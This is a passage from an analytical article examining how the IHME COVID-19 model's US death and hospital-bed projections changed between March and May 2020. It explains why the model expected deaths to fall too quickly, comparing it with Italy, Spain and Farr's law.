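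Excess demand is therefore best read as the number of beds a state had to find, and it was a poor estimate of how many patients would go without one. A state could avoid the projected crisis if hospitals found the beds or the patients never came. As of 10 April, New York had avoided it, according to The New York Times' *Virus Deaths Mount, but N.Y. Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals So Far* (2020).

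### What local patient records could replace

A hospital system with good records of its own patients does not need most of this chain. It can count each day's COVID-19 admissions a week or more before the patients who die appear in the death counts. It can also measure how many patients go on to intensive care and how long they stay, and use these figures to project the beds it will need without a ratio of admissions to deaths.

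A model can use the full range of hospital stays, but the March model used medians. The number of occupied beds depends on the mean stay, which a few very long stays can pull well above the median. For example, five patients who stay for 4, 6, 8, 14 and 28 days have a median stay of 8 days and a mean of 12, so they need 50% more beds than the median implies.

Joseph Lewnard of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues followed 1,840 people admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in California and Washington state by 22 April (Medical Xpress, 2020). The median stay was 9.3 days for survivors and 12.7 days for those who died. In March, IHME had assumed that survivors stayed longer. After adjusting for patients still in hospital, Lewnard's team estimated the chance of needing intensive care at 48.5% for men and 32% for women. At those rates, with equal numbers of men and women and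 IHME's eight-day stay, 100 admissions a day would fill about 320 intensive-care beds instead of 192.

Local records still leave some inputs uncertain, though. *Assumptions of US PPE Needs* (2020), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, estimated how much protective equipment the country would need. It drew on data from the Kaiser health system in the same two states and used 25% for intensive care, almost the same as IHME's figure. Part of the difference may come from how each calculation treated patients who were still in hospital. Records also show only who got a bed. IHME pointed out in April that overstretched hospitals, such as New York's, could not admit some moderately ill patients, which lowers admissions but not the need for beds.

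In March IHME was trying to cover all fifty states but had no comparable records for most of them. Bregman and Gallagher (2020), in *Inpatient Lengths of Stay, Number of ICU Days Among COVID-19 Patients Differ*, later compared the assumptions in IHME's April preprint with a much larger dataset of 94,875 admissions at 526 hospitals up to 29 July. Patients who died had survived longer in hospital than IHME assumed, and those who recovered had spent less time in hospital and in intensive care. Bregman and Gallagher, who worked for the research arm of a company that makes hospital-records software, suggested that treatment had improved or that the disease had changed. If so, even a length-of-stay estimate that was accurate in April would have been out of date by the summer.

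## What changed when the model was re-estimated in April and May 2020?

IHME issued new projections every few days through April and early May. Projected American deaths rose by about 16% in the first week, then fell by more than a third by mid-April, and had more than doubled from that low by 4 May.

| Release | Projected US deaths | 95% interval | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 | First wave, within four months |
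| 1 April | 93,765 | 41,399 to 177,381 | First wave |
| 2 April | 93,531 | 39,966 to 177,866 | First wave |
| 5 April | 81,766 | 49,431 to 136,401 | First wave, to 1 August |
| 8 April | 60,415 | – | To August |
| 13 April | 68,841 | – | To 4 August |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063 to 140,381 | To 4 August |
| 22 April | 67,641 | – | To 4 August |
| 27 April | 74,073 | 56,563 to 130,666 | To 4 August |
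| 28 April | 72,860 | – | To 4 August |
| 29 April | 72,433 | about 60,000 to 115,000 | To 4 August |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 | To 4 August |
| 10 May | 137,184 | 102,783 to 223,489 | To 4 August |
| 12 May | 147,040 | 113,182 to 226,971 | To 4 August |

Most of these figures come from IHME's own releases and update notes, including the notes of 2 and 5 April that Manchester Ink Link reprinted. The University of Washington published the total for 8 April, and the end date for 5 April comes from Ross (2020), *Researchers Lower Fatality Projections in Coronavirus Model Used by White House*. GeekWire kept a running tally in late April. The rounded interval for 29 April comes from a STAT article quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

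In the March and April models, deaths had almost stopped by July, so a later end date would have changed their totals little. In May, however, IHME expected people to go on dying of COVID-19 through the summer (CNN, 2020). The new figure of 134,475 therefore counted deaths only up to 4 August, whereas the earlier figure of 81,114 covered a whole wave. This means the outlook had worsened by more than the difference between the two figures.

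IHME advised readers in its update notes not to treat a change as substantive if the old and new intervals overlapped a lot. By that rule, none of the April revisions counted as substantive, since every central estimate that month fell well inside the March interval. But the central estimate in the May revision was above the top of the intervals from 27 and 29 April.

New York accounted for about half of the rise in the first week. By 2 April the team had eight more days of data on deaths in the state and had raised its projection there from roughly 10,000 deaths to 16,261.

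### Fewer beds for almost the same number of deaths

The 5 April release shows most clearly how separate the hospital part of the model was from the death part. Between 2 and 5 April, the projected need for beds fell by almost half, while the projected death total fell by 13%, to within 1% of the March figure.

| Projection | 2 April | 5 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 93,531 | 81,766 | −13% |
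| Deaths on the peak day | 2,644 | 3,130 | +18% |
| Hospital beds in use at the peak | 262,092 | 140,823 | −46% |
| Intensive-care beds in use at the peak | 39,727 | 29,210 | −26% |
| Ventilators in use at the peak | 31,782 | 18,992 | −40% |

The main cause was better hospital data. The March ratio of 11.1 admissions per death was based on only 46 deaths. According to the update note in Manchester Ink Link, the team now had data on 16,352 admissions and 2,908 deaths. IHME said the records came from states including New York, Massachusetts, Georgia, Colorado, Pennsylvania, Florida and California. The team calculated a separate ratio for each state with data on at least 50 deaths and used a pooled ratio of 7.1 for the others. The pooled ratio was still uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 12.7.

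Dividing the new admissions by the new deaths gives 5.6 rather than 7.1. The pooling method probably explains the gap, because it gives small states more influence than their patient numbers would and keeps a state such as New York, with thousands of patients, from dominating the average.

The lengths of stay changed too:

| Patients | March to 2 April | 5 April |
|---|---|---|
| Died | 8 or 10 days | 6 days |
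| Survived without intensive care | 15 days | 8 days |
| Survived with intensive care | 8 days, all in intensive care | 20 days, 13 of them in intensive care |

The re-estimated model no longer assumed that the sickest survivors went home a week before everyone else. The new lengths of stay slightly reduced the total number of beds needed, because stays became shorter for the many patients outside intensive care and longer only for the few inside it.

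A rough calculation suggests that these inputs explain part of the fall. With the March values, each death corresponded to about 10 survivors who stayed 12 days each, plus about nine days for the patient who died, or about 130 bed-days in total. With the new values, and 24% of patients still needing intensive care, the average survivor stayed 10.9 days. Each death then corresponded to 6.1 × 10.9 + 6, or about 72 bed-days, 44% fewer than before. The higher peak in daily deaths would have offset part of that reduction, leaving a fall of about 34%. Lower ratios of admissions to deaths in the hardest-hit states could account for the rest. At 5.6 admissions per death, the same calculation gives a fall of about 49%.

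For intensive care, the lower ratio and the longer stay nearly cancelled out (7.1/11.1 × 13/8 = 1.04), so these inputs cannot explain the 26% fall. The ratios for individual states, or a lower share of patients going to intensive care, may have contributed.

IHME published two different estimates of ventilator need on 5 April, approximately 25,000 in its press release and 18,992 in its update note. With 29,210 intensive-care beds, these estimates imply that 86% and 65% of intensive-care patients, respectively, would be on a ventilator. The April preprint, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, used 85%, up from 54% in March, so the press release was closer to the rate the team adopted.

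### More places that had peaked

The March model used data from Wuhan to estimate the time from distancing measures to the peak in daily deaths. On 5 April the team added seven regions where daily deaths seemed to have peaked: Madrid and Castile-La Mancha in Spain, and Lombardy, Piedmont, Liguria, Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany in Italy. These regions had reached their peaks faster than Wuhan, so the revised model predicted earlier peaks in several American states, including Florida, Virginia and Louisiana.

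This also narrowed the projected national epidemic. On 2 April the projected total of 93,531 deaths equalled about 35 days at the peak rate of 2,644 a day. By 5 April it equalled 26 days, as the peak had risen and the total had fallen, which is possible if deaths fall sooner. On 8 April the total dropped again, to 60,415. National Review reported that the projected national peak had moved to 11 April and the projected need for beds had fallen to 94,249.

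Deciding which places had peaked was difficult. *Appendix B* describes a program that fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of daily deaths and looked for places with at least 20 days of data where the curve had levelled off and was bending downwards. On the 10 April data, it picked out 31 of 107 locations, and the team's experts kept 19. The preprint lists only 13 as of 14 April: Wuhan, six Italian regions, four Spanish regions, and King and Snohomish counties in Washington state. It omits Castile-La Mancha, Piedmont and Tuscany, which were on the 5 April list. The most likely reason is that the team had mistaken a pause in deaths for a peak.

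A list of places that have already peaked also over-represents fast epidemics. Places where the epidemic grows too slowly to have peaked yet are left out, so the average time to peak comes out too short. The team acknowledged that although it now had thirteen examples of a peak, it still had only one of a complete decline, from Wuhan.

On 5 April the team also dropped one of its two types of curve, the one in which late closures directly raised the final death rate. That type had performed poorly in tests on deaths not used for fitting. After that, the distancing number affected only the date of the peak.

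### Weights from mobile phones

The 5 April release used three schemes for counting the days before distancing, where the March model had used one. The first kept the March values. The second counted a day with one measure in force as 0.86 of a day and a day with two as 0.57, and the third counted each as a full day. For the imaginary state that reached three measures after 15 days, the three schemes give counts of 9.0, 11.6 and 15. The team averaged the resulting forecasts. Under all three schemes, the count still did not depend on which orders a state had issued.

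On 17 April IHME (2020) switched to weights from mobile-phone data. The team used a regression to estimate how much people's movements had dropped after each type of order. It did this separately for Google's data on visits to shops, workplaces and public transport, Descartes Labs' data on distance travelled and SafeGraph's data on time at home. It then turned the estimates into weights that add up to about 1:

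| A day without | Google | Descartes Labs | SafeGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any limit on gatherings | 0.222 | 0.129 | 0.206 |
| A stay-at-home order | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.277 |
| School closures | 0.370 | 0.274 | 0.201 |
| Any business closures | 0.176 | 0.212 | 0.141 |
| Closure of all non-essential businesses | 0.151 | 0.178 | 0.175 |

School closures have more than four times the weight of a stay-at-home order in the Google data, but the stay-at-home order has the larger weight in SafeGraph's. Many states issued these orders within days of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate in any regression. The team again ran one model for each source and combined the results.

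The new weights made a large difference to states with partial restrictions. Suppose a state had closed its schools, limited gatherings and shut its bars and gyms, but had not told people to stay at home or closed all non-essential businesses. Under the 5 April schemes it had one measure in force, and each day counted as between 0.67 and 1. Under the new weights each day counted as 0.23 with Google's data, 0.38 with Descartes Labs' and 0.45 with SafeGraph's. With a lower count, the model projected an earlier peak and fewer deaths.

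IHME attributed the fall in projected deaths from 68,841 to 60,308 partly to phone data showing that people in some states, especially in the South, had cut their movements earlier than the model had assumed. This slightly overstates what the method in *Appendix B* could capture. IHME used the phone data to set weights that were the same for every state, so if people in Alabama had stayed at home before any order, the formula would not have accounted for it. The preprint acknowledges that behaviour changed ahead of the orders in some places.

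On the same day, the team increased the time it assumed states would take to adopt any missing measures from seven days to 21. For the state with partial restrictions, this roughly offset the lower daily weights for future days. Seven days at 0.67 to 1 add 4.7 to 7 days to the count, while 21 days at 0.23 to 0.45 add 4.9 to 9.5. Days already past counted for less. IHME, however, told reporters in a press release that the model "no longer assumes any future changes in social distancing mandates", which contradicts both the preprint and the appendix.

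### Thirteen bell curves

By mid-April the team could see that deaths in many places did not follow a simple bell curve. Deaths in New York and Liguria stayed near their peak for much longer than in Madrid, and the team could not explain why. On 17 April it started combining several curves to allow for such plateaus.

For any place with at least 18 days of data, the program first fitted one bell curve as before. It then made 13 copies of that curve, with peaks two days apart, from 12 days before the original peak to 12 days after it. It gave each copy a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted sum of the copies matched the recorded daily deaths as closely as possible. Unequal weights can make the combined curve lopsided, and similar weights on neighbouring copies give it a flat top.

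The mixture allowed a longer peak but not a slow decline. In the earlier example of an early-peak state (α = 0.096), daily deaths under a single bell curve fall to half their maximum about nine days after the peak. With equal weights on all 13 copies of the curve, they fall to half about 14 days after the middle of the plateau, and total deaths are about 50% higher for the same maximum. But each copy is as narrow as the original and the last one peaks 12 days after that midpoint, so deaths still fall quickly once the plateau ends.

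The program also began to use hospital admissions as an early sign of deaths. It calculated the ratio of a place's deaths to its admissions up to eight days earlier, applied that ratio to recent admissions, and treated the result as provisional deaths for the next eight days. It gave these provisional deaths a fifth of the weight of actual deaths.

### Intervals from past errors

From 5 April, the width of the model's uncertainty intervals depended on its errors in tests on past data. The team fitted the model to the earlier part of each location's record and compared its forecast with the deaths recorded later. They repeated this for every possible cut-off and pooled the errors by how many days of data the model had and how far ahead it was forecasting.

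With 10 days of data, the typical error in a forecast of daily deaths two weeks ahead was 0.96 on a logarithmic scale, giving a 95% interval from less than a sixth of the central estimate to more than six times it. With 20 days of data, the typical error was 0.61, giving an interval from about a third of the estimate to a little over three times it.

This was a real improvement on a method that had taken the bell shape for granted. It still left out some of the uncertainty:

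- The team used the spread of past errors and ignored their average. If every forecast had been 30% too low, the spread would have been small and the interval would have stayed centred on a number that was too low.
- While the model was forecasting one location's hidden deaths, it could use all the data from the other locations, including deaths from later dates. A real forecaster would not have had them.
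- No location had much more than a month of data, so the team had no errors for forecasts further ahead than that. For June and July it reused the errors from the longest forecasts it could check.

Between 2 and 5 April, re-estimation narrowed the uncertainty interval for total deaths but raised the upper limit for deaths on the peak day from 4,136 to 7,703.

### What the April preprint projected

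In the preprint, which IHME posted in late April with the projections of 17 April, projected deaths were 26% lower than in the March model three weeks earlier. Projected peak excess demand for hospital beds fell 86%, from 64,175 to 9,079 (interval 253 to 61,937). Projected excess demand for intensive-care beds fell 46%, from 17,380 to 9,356.

Excess demand fell so much further than deaths partly because it is the difference between the beds needed and the beds available. From 2 April to the preprint, the projected number of beds in use at the peak fell by 74%, to 68,884, and the projected shortage fell by 90%. In the preprint, excess demand was slightly higher for intensive-care beds than for hospital beds of all kinds, which is possible because the team compared supply and demand for the two separately. A state with empty wards but too few intensive-care beds adds only to the intensive-care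 shortage.

The preprint contains several errors. Its conclusion describes 1,584,737 deaths across the United States and the European Economic Area as an "alarming number", but the totals elsewhere in the preprint are 60,308 for the United States and 143,088 for the European Economic Area, or 203,396 together. The larger figure is nearly eight times that sum and matches nothing else in the paper. The abstract also gives Europe's excess demand as 120,080 beds, but in the results section that is the total number in use and the excess is 28,270. The American peak on 15 April is "almost 3,500" deaths in the preprint and 2,481 in the press release of 17 April, which left out presumed COVID-19 deaths that New York City had just added to its count. None of this affects the projections on the website.

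The projected total rose slowly again in the last ten days of April. On 27 April, IHME attributed the rise to flatter and longer peaks in many states, and to deaths not falling very quickly afterwards. The team was still using the mixture of bell curves and had not yet allowed for states lifting their measures.

### The May model

On 4 May IHME combined the curve with an SEIR model. The fitted curve, which had produced the whole projection to August, now provided only a smoothed record of deaths and a short extension of it. The team worked back from those deaths to the infections that had probably caused them, and fitted the SEIR model to these infections to estimate the transmission rate in each state on each day. It then looked at how this rate had varied with conditions in the state, and used the expected conditions to project the rate, then infections, and then deaths.

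IHME listed mobility, testing, temperature and population density as conditions that affected transmission. More movement increased transmission by bringing more people into contact. Testing and contact tracing reduced it, because people who learn they are infected can isolate. Density hardly changes from month to month, so it helped explain differences between states rather than changes over time.

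*People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (IHME, 2020) estimated that warmer weather also reduced transmission, by 2% to 3% for each additional degree Celsius. Murray called the effect of temperature "important, yet minimal", but ten degrees of warming would reduce transmission by about 18% to 26%, enough to bring a reproduction number of 1.1 down to between 0.8 and 0.9. An epidemic that was growing slowly in April would then be shrinking by July with no change in behaviour.

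The team also changed the model's inputs. According to *Analysis of the IHME COVID 19 Forecasting Model*, a set of slides from Kansas State University (Featherstone, Maddock and Featherstone, 2020), the team replaced its three-day average of deaths with ten-day smoothing and added case counts and hospital admissions. The team assumed that doubling the number of tests would raise the case count by 22% even if infections stayed the same. The slides also describe a move "from 7 to 13 to now 29 variables". The first two figures match the number of peaked locations for 5 and 17 April, so 29 is probably the number for May.

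The biggest difference was that the May model, unlike the earlier bell curve, could project infections levelling off or growing again if enough people resumed contact. Murray said on 10 May that it was not yet predicting a return to exponential growth. The projections accounted for the measures that 31 states were expected to ease by 11 May and assumed that the remaining measures would stay in place until infections were very low.

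With the May model, IHME also stopped publishing a date on which each state might safely relax some measures. It had published these dates since 17 April, based on when infections would drop below one per million people. On 27 April they ranged from 10 May for West Virginia to 20 July for North Dakota. The May model included assumptions about easing in the projection itself.

### Why the total nearly doubled

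On the day of the release, Murray told reporters that the increase was mainly due to many states' "premature relaxation of social distancing", according to a Politico report carried by KFF Health News. The Cato Institute, Alan Reynolds' employer, published the opposite view.

 

Reynolds had been following the model since early April, and in the Cato Institute article he called the easing of measures a "convenient excuse". He thought IHME had to double its estimate of 72,433 deaths because that number had never been realistic.

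The projection of 72,433 deaths was too low. When IHME replaced it on 4 May, Johns Hopkins had already counted more than 68,000 deaths, and about 1,500 people were dying each day, according to GeekWire. The projection allowed for only about 4,400 more deaths over three months. For it to hold, daily deaths would have had to halve every two days, and they had barely fallen since the middle of April. By 5 May, the count Reynolds used had reached 72,050.

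Reopening cannot have caused this. Under the delays that the modellers assumed, a death comes about 16 days after infection, so most deaths among people infected in a reopened shop on 1 May would have come after the middle of the month. IHME also warned, in a passage quoted in The Epidemiology Monitor's *Cumulative COVID 19 Deaths*, that the full effects of easing restrictions might not be known for a few weeks.

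But this shows only that the old total was too low, not how many of the 62,042 additional deaths were due to the easing of measures. The changes in individual states give a partial answer. New Jersey's projection rose from 7,246 to 16,044, and CNN reported an increase of about 7,800 in New York. Together the two states account for 27% of the national increase, and neither is among the 25 that Columbia University's *Projections Suggest Potential Late May COVID-19 Rebound* lists as having eased their stay-at-home orders, or planning to, as of 2 May.

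Massachusetts, Michigan and Pennsylvania are not on the list either. In a note of 4 May, reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington’s Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), IHME reported an increase of at least 2,000 deaths in each of them. Including these three states raises the share to at least 36%. This figure is less certain than the 27%, because IHME's list of 31 states went up to 11 May and may have included one or two of the five. IHME attributed the increases in these states partly to new death data and to a method that now allowed longer peaks and slower declines. It attributed the national increase to the combined effect of the new death model and changes in mobility and policy, a more careful account than the one Murray gave reporters.

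If daily deaths had halved every two weeks from 1,500 on 4 May, the total would have risen from 68,000 that day to about 98,000 by 4 August, or to about 111,000 if they had halved every three weeks. Either decline would have been faster than the country had seen so far. The forecast therefore needed to rise by 25,000 to 40,000 deaths even if no state had reopened. For the total to reach the projected 134,475, daily deaths would have to take more than five weeks to halve, and the easing of restrictions could plausibly explain some of that slowness.

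Reynolds went too far when he ruled out any effect of easing because IHME still projected falling deaths in the states that had eased. Easing could have slowed the decline, and a slower decline over three months adds up to many deaths. IHME noted on 10 May that mobility had begun to rise in several places before the formal easing, so contact between people could have increased even in states that kept their orders. Carlos Ungil, who charted the successive forecasts for the statistics blog post *Calibration and recalibration. And more recalibration. IHME forecasts by publication date* (2020), credited both the better model and the easing.

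IHME's estimates for the reopening states were also unstable. Between 4 and 10 May, its projection for Texas fell from 3,632 to 2,567 and its projection for Georgia fell from 4,913 to 3,596, although Georgia was one of five states where mobility had risen by at least 20 percentage points. Over the same period, California's projection rose from 4,666 to 6,086 and Florida's from 3,971 to 5,440. Georgia's 27% drop suggests that the revisions did not reflect a well-measured effect of easing restrictions.

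Running the May model with and without the easing could have settled the dispute. Instead, IHME changed the model and its assumption about easing on the same day and published a single projection. It began publishing comparisons later in 2020. The first, reported in Security Magazine's *New IHME COVID-19 model projects nearly 180,000 US deaths*, projected 179,106 deaths by 1 October, or 146,047 if at least 95% of people wore masks in public. A later set, IHME's *United States COVID-19 Scenarios 2020-2021* (2020), includes a reference scenario, a scenario in which states continued to ease their measures, and a scenario with universal mask use.

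## Why did it expect deaths to fall so fast?

The version of the model that IHME posted on 10 April projected that New York's last COVID-19 death would come on 20 May, and that the whole country would have fewer than 100 deaths a day by the end of May and none from 20 June. Deaths fell this fast in the projections because the model assumed that daily deaths would fall as steeply as they had risen, that three kinds of government order would work as well as Wuhan's lockdown, that every state would adopt those orders and keep them, and that the epidemic would end after one wave. The assumption of a steep fall caused most of the error in April and early May, while the assumption that states would keep their orders mattered more in the summer.

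### Eight days' worth of deaths, or thirty-seven

The April model projected that New York's daily deaths would drop to 48, or 6% of their peak, in about 15 days. On the bell curve, daily deaths t days after the peak are exp(−α²t²) of the maximum, so

exp(−α² × 15²) = 0.06, which gives α ≈ 0.112

In the model, deaths after the peak total √π/(2α) times the peak day's deaths, or about 8 times. For New York, with a peak of about 800 deaths a day, that meant about 6,300 more expected deaths.

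By 11 April, 15 days after Italy's peak, its daily deaths had fallen from 919 to 619, or 67% of the peak. If deaths fall by the same percentage every day, the daily rate of decline is −ln(0.67)/15, or about 2.7%, and total deaths after the peak are about 1/0.027, or 37, times the peak day's. At that pace, New York, with 800 deaths a day, would have nearly 30,000 more. The multiple depends heavily on a single noisy count (the 570 deaths of 10 April would give 29 instead of 37), but no reasonable reading of the Italian figures brings it near 8.

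The projected national curve fell more slowly than the state curves because the states peaked on different dates. It fell by only about 40% in the 15 days after the peak. On a bell curve, that means total deaths after the peak would be about 19 times the number on the peak day, which is still only half of what Italy's pace of decline implied.

An R slightly below 1 produces a slow decline like Italy's. When R is 0.9, ten infected people infect nine others, who infect about eight, so each round of infection is almost as large as the one before. When R is 0.5, ten people infect five, who infect two or three. The table assumes that a round takes five days.

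| Decline after the peak | Daily deaths after 15 days | Daily deaths after 30 days | Deaths still to come, as a multiple of the peak day's |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.5 | 13% of peak | 2% | 7 |
| R = 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 22 |
| R = 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 47 |
| Italy's pace | 67% | 45% | 37 |
| New York's bell curve | 6% | under 0.01% | 8 |

Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the number of people who die after the peak, but the difference was too small for anyone to measure reliably in April 2020.

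A symmetrical curve falls as fast as it rises. If each infected person infects 2.4 others on the way up, the starting value that Ferguson and colleagues assumed, this number (R) has to drop to about 0.42, or 1/2.4, for infections to fall at the same rate. That takes an 83% cut in contact between people. A 63% cut is enough to bring R down to 0.9 and make infections fall, but very slowly.

On the bell curve, deaths fall by a larger percentage each day after the peak. With New York's α, the daily fall reaches about 31% by day 15 after the peak and 53% by day 30. For a real epidemic to do this, people would have to cut their contacts further every week. A stay-at-home order lowers R and then, at best, holds it there, so deaths fall by a constant percentage and the curve has a long tail.

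### Two countries already past the peak

Readers of the website could check the decline against Italy and Spain within days. The dates in the table are the first after the last deaths shown on IHME's graphs.

| Country and date | Projected deaths | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 10 April | 335 | 570 |
| Italy, 11 April | 281 | 619 |
| Spain, 9 April | 372 | 655 |
| Spain, 10 April | 304 | 634 |
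| Spain, 11 April | 262 | 525 |

In both Italy and Spain, the projected deaths came to 52% of the recorded ones. Five daily counts are a small sample, but forecasts one to three days ahead should be the easiest to get right. Seven of the eight peaks that the team was then using to estimate the effect of distancing also came from these two countries.

The graph for Italy showed 610 deaths on 9 April, so the model forecast a 45% drop overnight. No bell curve of a plausible width falls that fast two weeks after its peak, so the fitted curve must have been well below the recorded deaths before the forecast began. One likely reason is that the program fitted cumulative deaths. Italy had nearly 20,000 deaths, so an error of 275 in one day's deaths changed the total by little more than 1%. The curve could therefore fit the total closely and still be far off on daily deaths.

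The model also expected deaths to fall too fast in Italy and Spain, which had national lockdowns. Weak American measures cannot explain those errors, so this comparison helps to separate the effect of the curve from that of the assumption about American distancing.

IHME's projection for France was also too low. On 7 April, it projected 15,058 French deaths by 4 August. The count had already reached 18,485 about ten days later, when *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* was written.

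Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, defend this kind of trial and error. They argue that comparing the early IHME predictions with the evidence gave modellers a real but purely descriptive understanding of the epidemic, one that did not explain how the disease spread. The team did learn from its errors that the top of the curve was wrong, but it still had no reason to expect a slow decline afterwards. When it introduced its more flexible mixture of curves on 17 April, the projected American total went down.

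### Would three orders work like Wuhan's lockdown?

On 11 April an online critic argued that the model in effect assumed nobody would catch the virus outside their own household once three of the four measures were in force. Deaths would continue for a few weeks among people already infected, then stop. If a death comes about three weeks after infection, a last death in New York on 20 May implies a last infection around the end of April, even though the subway was still running.

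Others replied that the model didn't include infections. A day with three measures counted as zero only in the sense that it no longer delayed the peak, and from then on the state's projection followed a curve taken from places that had already distanced. This reply describes the program correctly but doesn't justify the projection. Zero deaths after 20 May would mean that almost nobody caught the virus after April, whether or not the program tracked infections.

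Flaxman acknowledged IHME's reliance on Wuhan's experience when he told Nautilus in March, "We are assuming it will happen here in much the same way." Edward Kaplan, an epidemic modeller at Yale, responded that this was exactly what scared him, because no American restrictions were as severe as Wuhan's. Officials there had sealed off apartment buildings and taken people with suspected infections away from their homes. According to the IHME notes in Manchester Ink Link, only Alaska had a travel restriction strict enough to count by early April. The model therefore treated school closures, business closures and stay-at-home orders as equal to all of Wuhan's measures.

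The effect of this premise is hard to measure separately because it worked through the same curve. It made the model pessimistic about the date of the peak, since Wuhan took 27 days to get from its lockdown to its peak in daily deaths, longer than the Italian and Spanish regions that the team added on 5 April. The model was optimistic about what followed the peak because it expected every state to repeat Wuhan's decline to almost no new infections.

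IHME had three main arguments for the curve's shape. *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), the team's technical Appendix B, justifies an S-shaped curve on the general grounds that the death rate climbs slowly, then quickly, and flattens when distancing or "saturation" takes effect. This is a reason to expect deaths to level off eventually, but it doesn't establish how long that takes.

In its notes of 2 April, reprinted by Manchester Ink Link, the team also showed that its first projections had closely matched national deaths over the following week. This was a fair test of the projected rise, but it couldn't test the projected fall because deaths had not yet begun to decline.

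The third argument was that more places had passed their peaks. In *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, a mid-April STAT article reprinted by KQED, IHME professor Theo Vos said the team was growing more confident that places abroad were a good guide to the shape of the curve. By then Italy and Spain offered the best evidence on the decline, and deaths there were falling far more slowly than IHME's curve. Britta Jewell of Imperial College London and her colleagues objected in the same article that distancing policies probably did not have the same effect everywhere, so American deaths could stay high for longer than China's had.

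Many people outside IHME also expected a quick end. KQED reported that many epidemiologists thought American deaths would fall to ten or fewer a day by early June. A compartmental model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had projected that total cases would level off at about 600,000 in mid-April, but they passed a million before the end of the month. A transmission model can represent a slow decline only if the modeller sets R close to 1.

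### Orders kept in force, and a wave that ends

The assumption that every state would soon adopt the measures contributed little to the shortfall. Most large states had adopted them by early April, and Florida's stay-at-home order took effect on 3 April. Arkansas, Iowa, Nebraska and the Dakotas never issued such an order, but they have only about 3% of the country's population. New York and New Jersey, which both closed down early, accounted for much more of the error.

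The assumption that states would keep their measures in place mattered more. IHME stated this assumption, but a reader who took the projected total as a forecast would still have expected too few deaths once states reopened.

The 17 April projection of 60,308 deaths by 4 August was about 95,000 below the actual count of roughly 155,000. On 4 May about 1,500 Americans were dying each day, 60% of the 2,481 that IHME reported for the peak on 15 April. At that rate of decline, daily deaths halve every 26 days, almost exactly Italy's pace. By a rough calculation, if the decline had continued like this until 4 August, the total would have reached about 119,000, which is 59,000 above the projection and 36,000 below the actual count.

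| Part of the gap between 60,308 and roughly 155,000 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Slow decline at the pace of late April, before reopening could affect deaths | about 59,000 |
| Extra deaths after early May, as contact increased | about 36,000 |

The curve and the comparison with Wuhan explain about three-fifths of the shortfall, and the failure to keep distancing in place explains most of the rest. This split depends on two noisy daily counts. If deaths had been halving every three weeks, about 8,000 deaths would move from the upper row to the lower one. The calculation also treats the country as one epidemic, although deaths were falling in New York and still rising elsewhere.

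The team stated plainly in its April preprint that the projections did not include a resurgence or later waves. Some defenders took this to mean that the model's prediction of zero deaths in the summer applied only to the first wave. The critic's supporters answered that such a projection is almost true by definition, since any later death can count as part of the next wave.

The first wave had not ended by 4 August 2020 under either of IHME's definitions. Its March press release put the end of the wave at fewer than 10 deaths a day nationwide, and IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts for Europe* (2020) used 0.3 deaths per million people, which would be about 100 a day in the United States. American deaths stayed in the hundreds a day all summer. Every death up to 4 August therefore belonged in the total, and the forecast's limit to the first wave explains none of the shortfall to that date. The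 limit did make it easy to mistake a first-wave total for the toll of the whole epidemic. The Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* says that curves with a single peak encourage people to think that cases and deaths must decline steadily towards zero after the peak.

### Farr's law

William Farr, a British statistician, proposed in 1840 that epidemics rise and fall symmetrically, an idea that became known as Farr's law. He used similar reasoning in 1866 to predict the end of an outbreak of rinderpest, a cattle disease. According to *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, Farr noticed that the number of cases was still growing from one four-week period to the next, but by a smaller ratio each time. He concluded that the ratio would soon fall below 1. In the early twentieth century John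 Brownlee turned the idea into a formula by fitting a normal curve to case counts.

If each ratio between successive counts is a constant fraction of the ratio before it, the counts follow a bell curve. The same property makes the growth rate in IHME's curve fall by an equal amount every day.

In 1990 two American epidemiologists applied Farr's law to AIDS. Annual cases in the United States had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987. Each year's growth ratio was, on their estimate, about 0.865 times the last. Their projections were:

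| Year | Projected AIDS cases | Ratio to the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 21,978 | 1.137 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 0.983 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 0.850 |

The study projected that the US AIDS epidemic would peak in late 1988, fall to a low level by the mid-1990s and produce about 200,000 cases in all. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, compared this with the later record and showed that the peak came later and that the projection was a serious underestimate. A survey in the late 1980s had already suggested that the number of Americans carrying HIV was five times the number projected ever to develop AIDS. Nishiura's main objection was that the study gave no reason why an epidemic should follow a symmetrical bell curve. The curve did not account for how HIV spread or how long people carried the virus before they fell ill.

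IHME had a better reason to expect a decline, since governments had just closed much of the economy. Some theory also supports a symmetrical curve. Kermack and McKendrick, who introduced the standard compartmental model in the 1920s, approximated its deaths with one. But in their model an epidemic ends because it runs out of susceptible people. In the spring of 2020 most Americans were still susceptible, so the decline depended on how much people avoided contact, and that had no fixed relation to how fast deaths had risen.

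Jewell and Jewell (2021), in *On the role of statisticians and modelers in responding to AIDS*, wrote that modellers had used Farr's law "injudiciously" for both AIDS and COVID-19. Britta Jewell had criticised IHME's projections from the start, so this is not a neutral verdict. But they make a good argument that past epidemics are not a random sample from some larger population of epidemics. Adding more Italian regions to the data therefore could not improve the forecast of New York's decline in the way that adding patients to a clinical trial makes its result more precise. A Johns Hopkins review of *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* listed slow decreases and resurgences among the things IHME's approach could not capture well.

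### Britain, where the first projection was too high

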